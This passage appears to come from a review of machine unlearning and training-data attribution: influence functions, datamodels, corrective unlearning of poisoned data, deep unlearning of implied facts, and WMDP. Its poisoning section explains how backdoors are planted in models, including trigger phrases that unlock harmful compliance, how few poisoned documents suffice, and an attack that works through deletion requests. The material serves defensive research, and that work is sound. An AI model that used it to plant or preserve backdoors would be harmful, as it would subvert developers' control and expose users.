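A different approach is to look for the documents that caused an output, whether or not they resemble it. Finding text that matches the output is much easier. The tool OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the full training data of the OLMo 2 models, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, in about four and a half seconds for an answer of typical length. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also occur in the training data, keeps those with the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents that contain each one.

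OLMoTrace's developers warn that users shouldn't read the documents it shows as causes of the answer. Exact matching also has the same weakness as deletion with a large $n$. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but in longer ones each new name interrupted the match, and the true source no longer ranked first.

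An influence function estimates how the loss on an output would change if one example were missing from the training data. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $i$, $q$ the gradient of the loss on the output, and $N$ the number of training examples. The estimated change is

$$\Delta L_{\text{output}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i.$$

Without $H$, this estimate would be the inner product that Kim and colleagues used to predict how forgetting spreads. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. If the loss curves sharply along a weight, removing one example moves that weight very little, because a larger move would raise the loss on the other examples too much. Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 2 and 0.5, $g_i = (2, 1)$, $q = (3, 4)$ and $N = 1{,}000$. Dividing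 each entry of $g_i$ by the curvature gives $(1, 2)$, and the estimate is $(3 \times 1 + 4 \times 2)/1{,}000 = 0.011$. The output would become slightly less likely without the example, so the example supports it.

The formula approximates retraining well only when the loss has a simple bowl shape and training has reached the bottom, which isn't true of language models. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

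The definition also makes it harder to compile a forget set. If a thousand pages quote a chorus, removing any one of them hardly affects the model's ability to recite it, so each page has little influence even if together they are the only reason the model can recite the chorus. Adding up the pages' estimated influence doesn't fully solve this, because deleting the last few copies may affect the model far more than deleting the first few hundred.

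Influence functions can still find text that a rule misses. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how small models learn 15 features of English grammar, such as the choice of "themselves" rather than "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". They used hand-written rules, most from an earlier study, to identify the sentences that directly show each feature. From the rest, they deleted the 60,000 sentences with the greatest estimated influence, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model.

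Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences of the same length with similarly common words. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of 12. Deleting 60,000 sentences chosen by keyword search also did less damage than deleting the influential ones. Because the models were actually retrained, these results are good evidence that the influential sentences contributed to what the models learned. But the models had only 67 million weights and 2.4 million training sentences, and a grammatical habit draws on far more of the corpus than a fact or a lyric does. *Under the Influence* (2026), which also used small models, cautions that isolating a single fact is hard and that influence scores are sensitive to chance variation in training.

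### Predicting what retraining would do

Datamodels measure the influence of training examples by experiment. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output on an input $x$. They then fit a coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ for each training example, so that the sum of the coefficients for a subset's examples, plus a constant, predicts the output of a model trained on that subset.

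In the paper behind the summary that discusses Harry Potter, *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) use datamodels for unlearning. To predict how a model would respond to $x$ after retraining without a forget set $F$, they subtract the coefficients of the examples in $F$ from the current model's response $f_x(\theta)$:

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x).$$

If an image classifier gives a photograph a score of 5 for "cat", and the two photographs in the forget set have coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted score is 5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 3. Georgiev and colleagues then fine-tune the model to produce the predicted scores on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set. Gradient ascent, which has no such target, stops too early for some examples and too late for others.

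When Georgiev and colleagues gave the fine-tuning step the true scores from retrained models, it came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the computing time. Predicted scores worked nearly as well. Fitting the datamodels takes much more computation because it requires training many models. They trained between 1,000 and 40,000 to study how accuracy depends on the number. TRAK, an approximation related to influence functions, needed about a thousandth of the computation and gave worse results, though still better than earlier unlearning methods.

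The method takes the forget set as given. In principle, the coefficients could also help find it, because the examples with the largest $\beta_i(x)$ most support the response to $x$. Georgiev and colleagues tested only image classifiers with few categories, and say that extending the method directly to language models would require a great deal of computation.

### How well attribution works on large models

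The largest model in a published test of influence functions appears to be Apertus-70B, which has 70 billion weights. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples so that they could search the gradients repeatedly. They say that testing at the scale of pretraining remains to be done.

Checking LoRIF's accuracy by retraining was feasible only on a much smaller model, GPT2-small, which has 124 million weights. The predicted effects of leaving out parts of the training data had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the outputs of models retrained without those parts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A slower method, EK-FAC, scored 0.39 but took 20 hours to process 487 queries, against less than five minutes for LoRIF. In a separate test with 1,024 training examples, Li and colleagues removed single examples and found a correlation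 of about 0.40. A curator who compiled a forget set from such scores would miss many of the examples that matter and include many irrelevant ones.

Retraining a 70-billion-weight model for each test would take too much computation, so Li and colleagues used a weaker check. They trained the model for one more step on the examples that LoRIF had retrieved and measured how much more likely the output became. The average increase was 0.39%, about twice that of an earlier method. This small increase doesn't show that the model would lose the output if it were retrained without those examples.

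The largest pretraining corpus that researchers have searched in full with such a method seems to be the one in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced the factual answers of a model with 8 billion weights through all 160 billion tokens of its training data, less than a twenty-fifth of what OLMoTrace covers. The task gets much harder with more candidates. TRAK scored 0.401 when it picked out the sentences that state a fact from about 300 others, on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first, but only 0.001 when it had 19.6 million sentences to choose from.

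Chang and colleagues' own method, TrackStar, was better than TRAK and the other methods they compared at finding text that raised the probability of an answer. But BM25, the keyword search that Jha and colleagues also used, was better at finding passages that state the fact. Many of the passages TrackStar ranked highly didn't contain the fact but reinforced common names or the kind of answer that usually follows such a question. A developer who put those passages in a forget set would risk damaging the model's answers about other people and places. The two kinds of search agreed more closely as models grew and trained on more text, so the difference may be smaller in today's largest models. Chang and colleagues couldn't afford to retrain without the passages they found, so they couldn't check whether deleting them would make the model forget the fact.

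## Poisoned training data of which only part is found

The near-copies that Liu and colleagues' deletion rule left in the corpus were there by accident, but an attacker may deliberately plant text that is hard to find. In data poisoning, an attacker changes part of a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a specific condition, usually when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary tests can easily miss this backdoor because they don't include the phrase.

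A developer who discovers such an attack will probably have found only some of the poisoned examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) use the term "corrective unlearning" for repairing a model using only a partial list.

### Repairing a model from part of the list

Let $M \subseteq D$ be the manipulated examples in the training data $D$, and let the forget set $F \subseteq M$ contain the ones the developer has identified. The identified fraction is

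$$\alpha = \frac{|F|}{|M|},$$

which is the recall of the forget set. Its precision is 100% by assumption, although Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer might also flag clean examples. They also assume that $F$ is a random sample of $M$. This is reasonable if the developer has closely inspected a random part of the training data, but less so if the developer was tipped off about a single website.

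Two scores measure the result. Let $Q$ be the set of inputs on which the manipulation causes errors, such as all images that contain the trigger. If $f$ is the repaired model and $y$ the correct label for an input $x$, the corrected accuracy and the retained accuracy are

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}} = P\big(f(x) = y \mid x \in Q\big), \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{retain}} = P\big(f(x) = y \mid x \notin Q\big).$$

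When a person asks a company to delete certain records, a model retrained without those records is the gold standard by definition. A developer removing poisoned data wants correct answers instead, and the data that remain after deletion, $D \setminus F$, still contain every poisoned example that nobody found. Retraining on them can teach the model the same backdoor, so it is the gold standard only when $\alpha = 1$. More computing power wouldn't help, because the developer doesn't know what else to leave out.

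### Tests on image classifiers

Goel and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets each with 50,000 small training images, sorted into 10 and 100 categories respectively. To plant a backdoor, they turned about three pixels white in the bottom right corner of 500 images (1% of the data) and relabelled those images as one category. In a separate test, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar categories, cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 (10% of the data) and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100 (1%). They then varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.

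With swapped labels, retraining improved the corrected accuracy steadily as more of the manipulated images were identified. With the backdoor, retraining failed even when 80% of the manipulated images had been identified. Other methods that train on the remaining data, including SCRUB, also did poorly against the backdoor. SCRUB pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set while preserving its answers on everything else. BadT, which trains the model to give random answers on the forget set, did poorly against both manipulations, since a random answer is rarely the correct one.

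Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. It involves no further training. For each weight $\theta_k$, it estimates how sensitive the loss is to that weight on the forget set ($I_{F,k}$) and on the remaining data ($I_{R,k}$), and takes the ratio $r_k = I_{F,k}/I_{R,k}$. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, SSD shrinks the weight:

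$$\theta_k' = \frac{\theta_k}{c\, r_k},$$

where $c$ is a constant. With a threshold of 10 and $c = 0.1$, a weight with a ratio of 5 stays as it is, while a weight with a ratio of 200 shrinks to a twentieth of its value. The missed images do count among the remaining data, but 450 poisoned images out of 49,950 should have little effect on the average sensitivity.

SSD works only if a few weights are responsible for the bad behaviour. The backdoor links one visual pattern to one label, and Goel and colleagues found a few weights with ratios as high as 800. With swapped labels, no ratio reached 200, no small group of weights stood out, and SSD failed completely even with the full list.

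When SSD removed the backdoor, it also damaged the rest of the model, lowering retained accuracy by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5%, and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, from 73.8%. The outcome depended heavily on SSD's threshold and constant, and Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each result. They chose a combination without using the trigger, based on the model's accuracy on other images and how many of the identified images it now classified differently.

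The pattern was similar on PCam, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes that a model classifies by whether they contain cancer. Retraining failed until most of the poisoned images had been found, while SSD worked once only a few had been found. SCRUB also did well, because there are only two categories, so moving the model away from the wrong answer leads it to the right one.

### How many missed examples are enough

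If a developer finds and removes 400 of the 500 poisoned images ($\alpha = 0.8$), 100 remain among 49,600, or 0.2% of the data. Retraining means training a new model on this remaining data, so its failure to remove the backdoor implies that 100 poisoned images are enough to plant it.

Goel and colleagues also ran experiments with only 100 poisoned images and say the results were consistent with the others. But for cases where 80% or less of the poisoned images were identified, the caption to their charts reports poor performance only when 1% or 2% of the data was poisoned. One possible reason is that finding 80 of 100 poisoned images leaves only 20, which may be too few to teach the model the backdoor.

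Suppose that $k$ poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor and that the attacker has planted $m$. Retraining fails if at least $k$ remain, which means that

$$(1-\alpha)\,m \ge k, \quad \text{or} \quad \alpha \le 1 - \frac{k}{m}.$$

If poisoning works whenever at least $k = 100$ poisoned images remain, the developer must find more than 80% of 500 poisoned images, but more than 98% of 5,000. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, finding any fixed percentage below 100% is not always enough.

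### Using known examples to find the rest

A developer could train a detector on the poisoned examples already found and use it to search for the rest. Goel and colleagues argue that this may be impossible when the known examples are few, the data have many dimensions and the manipulation is hard to detect.

A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at every pixel. A simple detector multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results and flags the image if the total passes a threshold. Even this detector has 3,073 adjustable values, counting the threshold. If the developer has 500 known examples, many different settings of those values will flag all 500 but disagree about other images, and the developer can't tell from the known examples which setting is right.

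This limit from learning theory applies to guarantees that cover all possible manipulations, but some manipulations are easy to find. Someone looking through 50 images with the same white pixels in the corner might well notice the pattern. Attackers can choose subtler triggers, though, and Goel and colleagues want methods that work without knowing what kind of manipulation to expect.

### Whether the missed examples share a pattern

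Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that retraining did much worse against the backdoor than against swapped labels because the backdoored images have more in common, a property they call regularity. If a developer misses a few randomly mislabelled images, the retrained model may learn those wrong labels, but the damage goes no further. By contrast, a few missed images with the same trigger can teach the model to misclassify every image that contains it.

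Their method, REM, tries to let the missed examples do their damage in a part of the model that the developer will throw away. It adds new neurons to the trained model, then applies negative preference optimization to the forget set to remove the corruption from the original neurons. This step uses none of the remaining data, so it can't teach the corruption again, but it does lower the model's general accuracy. REM repairs that by training on the full dataset. During this repair, every example passes through all the original neurons and a subset of the new ones. All the identified examples share one subset, which learns the corruption. The aim is for anything the missed examples teach to go into the new neurons as well. REM then deletes them. (Some training methods set aside such neurons from the start.)

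Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, labels swapped between two categories, or a backdoor. The table gives averages over all three kinds of corruption and over the fraction of corrupted images identified, which ranged from 10% to 100%. Potion is a successor to SSD.

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
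| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Gradient ascent repaired more of the damage than retraining did, because it never trains on the images the developer missed. The averages hide large differences. Potion, for example, removed the backdoor very well but ruined the model when the corrupted images had little in common. REM did almost as well as a version that was given every corrupted image when assigning the new neurons, which suggests that a method designed for partial lists can make up for much of what the list leaves out.

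RELOAD, from Newatia and colleagues, also repaired a CIFAR-10 model with only 10 of the 100 poisoned images identified. This is surprising, because its last step trains the model on data that include the other 90. In their CIFAR-100 test, BadT did better than RELOAD but took much more computation. BadT had been one of the weaker methods in Goel and colleagues' experiments, so it is hard to say which method a developer should trust.

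Deleting only part of the poison can be worse than deleting none of it. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack in which somebody plants examples that have little effect at first, then triggers the harm by asking for some of them to be deleted.

### Language models

All these results come from image classifiers. Language models produce open-ended text and train on far more data, so the same percentages may not apply to them.

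Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested both kinds of model. Their language model was GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They poisoned 1.5% of the 25,000 training reviews. Each poisoned review contained a trigger word, such as "Disney", which also replaced the verdict at the end. They then gave the unlearning methods every poisoned review, so $\alpha$ was 1, and allowed each method about a tenth of the computation used for the original training.

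None of the methods tested on GPT-2 removed the backdoor as retraining would have. The list of poisoned data was complete, so the failure was due to the methods or the limited computation. Performance also depended on the type of attack. Two methods that largely removed the traces of random noise added to GPT-2's training inputs failed against the backdoor.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on simple classifiers. Poisoned examples moved the weights further than clean ones did, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also moved the weights almost at right angles to the gradients from clean examples. In the terms Kim and colleagues used to predict how forgetting spreads, the inner product is close to zero, so further training on clean data hardly affects the backdoor. If that holds for larger models, a developer needs poisoned examples to remove a backdoor.

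Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned text into the data.

Their main experiment gives some indication of how many poisoned documents a developer could miss without the attack succeeding. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted documents in which a trigger was followed by random tokens, so that the models would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 250 such documents, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough for the attack to work.

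Souly and colleagues didn't test deletion, but retraining after an incomplete deletion is the same as training with less poison. If an attacker had planted 1,000 of these documents and a developer found 750, a model retrained with the other 250 still in its data would probably still have the backdoor. Finding 900 would leave 100, which was too few to create the backdoor in these experiments. If the attacker had planted 10,000, the developer would have to find 9,900 to leave only 100. Other backdoors may need more or fewer documents.

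Several defences for language models look for signs of the attack instead of relying on a list of poisoned documents. *DUP* (2025) gives each input an anomaly score, flags those above a threshold, and trains the model to move away from its old predictions on them. A lower threshold would catch more poisoned inputs but also flag more clean ones. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) searches for trigger words by training only the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, and looking for tokens whose embeddings change unusually. It then replaces only the numbers that changed most, which leaves most of the model untouched.

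*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses a poisoned model's own description of its trigger to unlearn the backdoor. This reduced the attacks' success rates to between 0% and 5.1% on five poisoned models. A developer who knows the trigger can write new examples that contain it, so finding every poisoned document matters much less. But an attacker could plant several backdoors with different triggers, and knowing one trigger wouldn't necessarily reveal the others.

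## A fact that other facts imply

When a developer wants a model to forget a fact, the text that lets people infer that fact may never mention it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Anyone who gets those two facts from the model can infer that Mount Fuji is a volcano. A better search could find a poisoned document that a developer overlooked, because the document still contains the attacker's trigger, but a search for a fact can miss text that only helps to imply it.

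Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call the unlearning of a fact deep only if nobody can deduce it from the facts the model retains. They call it superficial if the model loses the fact but retains others that imply it.

### Choosing what to remove

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Ann is Bob's mother. The model knows that Ann is a woman, and it also knows three related facts:

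- Bob is Ann's son.
- Ann is Carl's mother.
- Bob and Carl are full siblings.

"Bob is Ann's son" implies the target by itself, so the developer must remove it along with the target. Full siblings have the same mother, so "Ann is Carl's mother" and "Bob and Carl are full siblings" together also imply the target. Neither does so alone, so the developer needs to remove only one of them. Either choice makes the model forget a fact about Carl that nobody asked it to forget.

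Wu and colleagues state this in terms of a set of known facts $K$ and a set of rules $\mathcal{R}$, such as the rule that full siblings share a mother. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, \mathcal{R})$ contains $K$ and everything that follows from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A method that removes the facts $U$ has deeply unlearned the target $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, \mathcal{R}).$$

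The set $U$ is minimal if no smaller part of it would have the same effect. The example has two minimal sets, each with three facts, including the target.

The number of choices grows quickly. If $m$ separate chains of deduction lead to the target, and chain $i$ consists of $\ell_i$ facts that occur in no other chain, the developer can break each chain at any one of its facts. This gives $\ell_1 \times \ell_2 \times \dots \times \ell_m$ minimal sets. Ten chains of two facts each give 1,024 minimal sets.

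Chains in real families overlap, so some choices remove more facts than others. Suppose the model also knows that Ann is Dora's mother and that Dora is a full sibling of both Bob and Carl. The developer could remove "Ann is Carl's mother" and "Ann is Dora's mother", or the two facts that link Bob to his siblings. Removing "Ann is Dora's mother" and "Bob and Carl are full siblings" would not work, because the model could still link Ann to Bob through Carl and then Dora. The developer would also have to remove the fact that Carl and Dora are siblings. That set of three removals is minimal, since none of them can be skipped, but it removes one more fact than necessary.

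### Unlearning a single family relationship

Wu and colleagues tested deep unlearning on an invented family network because they found real knowledge bases too noisy and incomplete. Their dataset, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 fictitious people through 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and includes 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. For more than half of the facts, their search algorithm found between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

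They fine-tuned four models on all 700 facts, then used each unlearning method to try to remove a single relationship, repeating this for 55 targets. They gave each method only the target fact, not the facts that imply it. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tested the task-vector method, which involves training a copy of the model on the target until it overfits, then subtracting a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. They also tested a version of the method that Eldan and Russinovich used on the Harry Potter novels.

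Recall here measures what the model has forgotten and not what a list contains. It is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

A model that forgets only the target and "Bob is Ann's son" has a recall of two-thirds. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the chosen minimal set that the model still knows. The table gives each method's average accuracy, in per cent, once its recall was at least 80%.

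| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Harry Potter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66 | 53 | 56 | 13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 62 | 41 | 56 | 21 |
| Llama2-7B | 77 | 69 | 64 | 7 |
| Llama3-8B | 72 | 74 | 63 | 19 |

Even the best method lost 23% of everything else the model had learned about these people when it removed most of what implied one fact. (The Harry Potter method scored so low because its recall usually stopped rising well below 80%.) Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage. When it removed more, it damaged the model's knowledge of family relationships more than its knowledge of birthplaces and jobs. The two Llama models generally did better than the smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts are connected, but four models from three families are weak evidence for that.

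The 80% recall threshold is also lenient, because the target can still be deduced unless the model has lost every fact in at least one minimal set, which means 100% recall. On the other hand, none of the methods had a retain loss, which might have protected some of the unrelated facts.

Wu and colleagues assume that a person extracts the supporting facts and makes the deduction. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model itself still uses a fact that it no longer states. A model that has forgotten that Louis Joseph was a French citizen shouldn't be able to name the continent where he held citizenship. NPO reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on direct questions by 72% of its original value, but by only 27% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false conclusion. RMU reduced accuracy by only 22% on direct questions, but by 81% on questions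 answered by eliminating alternatives. A developer can't predict from one kind of question how the model will do on another. Part of the difference may come from guessing, since a continent is easier to guess than a country.

### Finding the chains and cutting them

If forgetting doesn't spread along the chains by itself, a developer could look for the chains and add the necessary facts to the list. Wang, Niu and colleagues do this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) with a method called DUMIC. They ask the model about the subject of the target fact, note every name in the answer, and ask how each one is related to the subject. They then repeat the process from the new names until they reach the object of the target fact or a limit on the chain's length. They also decode names from the model's intermediate activations, because the model may associate a name with the subject without including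 that name in its answer. Another language model discards chains that don't support the target fact.

The remaining facts form a network, and DUMIC chooses the facts to remove by solving a standard problem called the minimum cut. Each fact $t$ has a cost $c(t)$, equal to the model's confidence in it, and the method picks the cheapest set $C$ that breaks every chain:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t).$$

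If the model is 90% confident that Ann is Carl's mother and 60% confident that the boys are siblings, DUMIC removes the sibling fact. Confidence is only a rough measure of how much usefulness is lost by removing a fact, because it can be high for trivia and lower for something useful.

The tests used facts about Harry Potter characters that two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, already knew. For each model, Wang, Niu and colleagues chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains. They checked the results against chains from a separate network of facts extracted from the novels. A chain scores 1 if the model gets any fact in it wrong after unlearning. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest link. Each cell below gives the average chain score, then the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer didn't change.

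| Model and method | Targets only | Targets and cut | Targets and all supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NPO with retain loss | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.61 |
| Qwen, SimNPO | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.65 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain loss | 0.39 / 0.93 | 0.58 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.20 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.42 / 0.90 | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.79 |

Listing every supporting fact broke the most chains but did far more collateral damage than the cut. A high chain score can also be misleading, because a model that gets every answer wrong would score 1. With plain gradient ascent and the longest list, Gemma scored 1, but it changed its answer on every nearby fact and got nothing right on a reasoning test. On Qwen, SimNPO broke most chains even when the list contained only the targets. Some of the 100 targets may have been links in one another's chains.

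The cut can break only the chains that the search finds. It found at least one valid chain for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, but on Gemma it found 1,376 valid chains in total, compared with 2,794 in the network built from the novels. On Qwen, the chain score averaged over five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and Wang, Niu and colleagues suspect that the search missed more of the chains to the added targets. They accept that finding everything related to a fact is infeasible.

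### Forgetting related knowledge without listing it

In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding related facts to the forget set helps a model forget. They invented 12 people with 10 attributes each and wrote two question-and-answer pairs for every attribute, one stating it and one about something logically related. For example, if one pair states that a patient has diabetes, the other might state that he needs regular insulin. They trained Llama-2-7B on both kinds of pairs, then used gradient ascent to make it forget. The model forgot the stated attributes better when the forget set also contained the related pairs, and its general usefulness was about the same. It also forgot the stated attributes better if it had never learned the related pairs.

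They conclude that the model had been reconstructing the attributes from related knowledge, but other explanations fit too. A forget set with both kinds of pair is twice as long, so the model may have had more training against material about the same people. They also describe the related facts in the data as inferred from the stated attributes, but reconstruction requires inferring the attributes from the related facts.

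The UIPE paper considers a complete set of related knowledge infeasible to build for a real model, because the training data is so large and it is difficult to find out what a model knows. UIPE needs no such set. It applies gradient ascent to the requested facts, then extends the resulting weight change further in the same direction. This extra step should also weaken related facts that have similar gradients. However, it will equally weaken any fact the model should keep whose gradient points the same way. Kim and colleagues also found almost no special overlap between requested and omitted facts about the same author.

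UIPE improved several unlearning methods on TOFU. But TOFU's facts have few logical connections, so those results can't show whether UIPE removes facts that imply the target fact.

### A fact that no document contains

All the facts in Ann's family could at least be listed, because each is a statement the model may have read. A model can also learn something from many documents together, even if no single document states or implies it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether a model could recover a dangerous fact after a developer had deleted every explicit mention of it from the training data.

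In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with code names. One document might give the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no document named Paris or any known city within 2,000 km of it. When asked which city a code name stood for, the trained models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked to pick a typical food of the place from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

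GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents into its prompt and allowed no written reasoning. This suggests that the models made the inference during training rather than when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

Removing one fact would not block this inference, because three distances, if exact, would normally be enough to locate a city. A complete forget set would therefore have to contain all but two of roughly 5,000 documents. A curator could find those documents easily, because they all contain the code name. Treutlein and colleagues ran another task without any names, in which models had to infer a pair of hidden arithmetic functions from examples, and the models did poorly, though better than chance. The evidence is therefore weaker when the documents share no name, which is when a search would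 be most likely to fail. Treutlein and colleagues also judged in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning than these tasks. Real training data contain many irrelevant documents, which could make such inferences harder, but they think the greater variety of the data might also make them easier.

*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* reports that a model adopted Hitler's persona after being fine-tuned on 90 harmless details that match his biography without uniquely identifying him, such as a liking for Wagner. A search for documents about Hitler would have found none of these details. But the experiment put them in a dataset of their own, whereas a real corpus would mix them with billions of unrelated sentences.

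Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city task on Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The model hardly ever made the inference when they added weights at every layer, but it sometimes did when they added them at a single layer in the middle of the model. They found that the training mostly added one nearly constant vector to the model's activations, and they suggest that this vector steers the model towards a concept it has already learned. If so, the model is linking a new label to a city it already knows, which is easier than piecing together a fact that it has never seen.

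### Where a request could stop

Removing everything that implies a fact might mean removing a great deal of ordinary knowledge. For example, if a model must forget who runs a company, reports that a person oversees its operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions all suggest the answer. No removal request can reasonably cover all of that. This rules out the widest reading of deep unlearning, but a developer can still choose a narrower one.

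The narrowest sensible list includes only the target and statements that mean the same thing. Removing "Bob is Ann's son" takes away nothing the model should keep, because anyone who wants the target forgotten wants that forgotten too. If the list must also block short chains of strict deduction that lead to the target, it needs at least one fact from each chain, though chains that share a fact can be blocked together. Wu and colleagues found that this can mean removing more than ten facts for a single target. Some of those facts are about people like Carl, who made no request and might object.

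Probable inference needs a cutoff. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes that a person or a strong language model act as a judge and score how well the target can be inferred from the facts left in the tested model. The target would count as unlearned if the score is no higher than a chosen value $\gamma$. With a low $\gamma$, the developer would also have to remove the board meetings and the signatures. The result also depends on how well the judge reasons, so a model that passes with one judge could fail with a better one.

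Unlearning should normally leave general knowledge intact. A developer could stop a model from inferring that a patient has diabetes by making it forget what insulin is for, but that would harm every other user who asks about insulin. It's better to remove the fact that this patient takes insulin. Wu and colleagues build this choice into their definition by treating the rules as fixed. DUMIC protects whichever fact the model has higher confidence in. That will usually be the general one, but perhaps not if the patient is famous and the medical fact is obscure.

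Limits on chain length don't help with City 50337, where thousands of documents each contribute a little. In that case, the developer can only decide how accurately the model may guess.

What the list must cover also depends on what is already public. If a family website shows that Ann is Carl's mother, removing that fact from the model protects nobody, because a user can combine the website with the model's knowledge that Bob and Carl are siblings to deduce that Ann is Bob's mother. The developer should remove the sibling fact instead. If both facts are public, anyone can make the deduction without the model. The list therefore needs to cover only chains in which the model supplies a link that people can't easily get elsewhere. This limit fits the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity, which considers the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. To apply it, however,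 the developer must know what is already public about Ann's family.

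## A field of hazardous knowledge represented by a sample

Knowledge of how to make weapons spans whole areas of biology, chemistry and computing, and nobody could list it all. Unlike in the Ann and Bob example, a developer who wants a model to forget this knowledge has no single target fact from which to trace chains. Researchers instead give the unlearning method a sample of specialist texts and hope that forgetting spreads to the rest of the field. By their measures, it often does, even when the sample is tiny.

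### How WMDP stands in for a field

Most of this research uses WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It contains multiple-choice questions for measuring hazardous knowledge and collections of text for removing it. The first version had 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and the version in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published in 2024, has 3,668. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A public collection of the most dangerous facts would help an attacker, so the questions test knowledge that leads up to those facts, resembles them or forms part of them.

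For the biology forget set, WMDP's developers collected research papers, including those they had used to write the questions. For computer security, they ran a keyword search on GitHub, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much practical detail it gave about attacks, and kept only passages that scored at least 9. This favours precision over recall, because it discards background material that an attacker might also need. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

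The unlearning method never trains on the questions, so a lower score shows that forgetting has spread at least from the texts to questions about them. For biology, a lower score is weaker evidence that forgetting has spread to papers outside the collection, because many of the answers presumably come from papers inside it.

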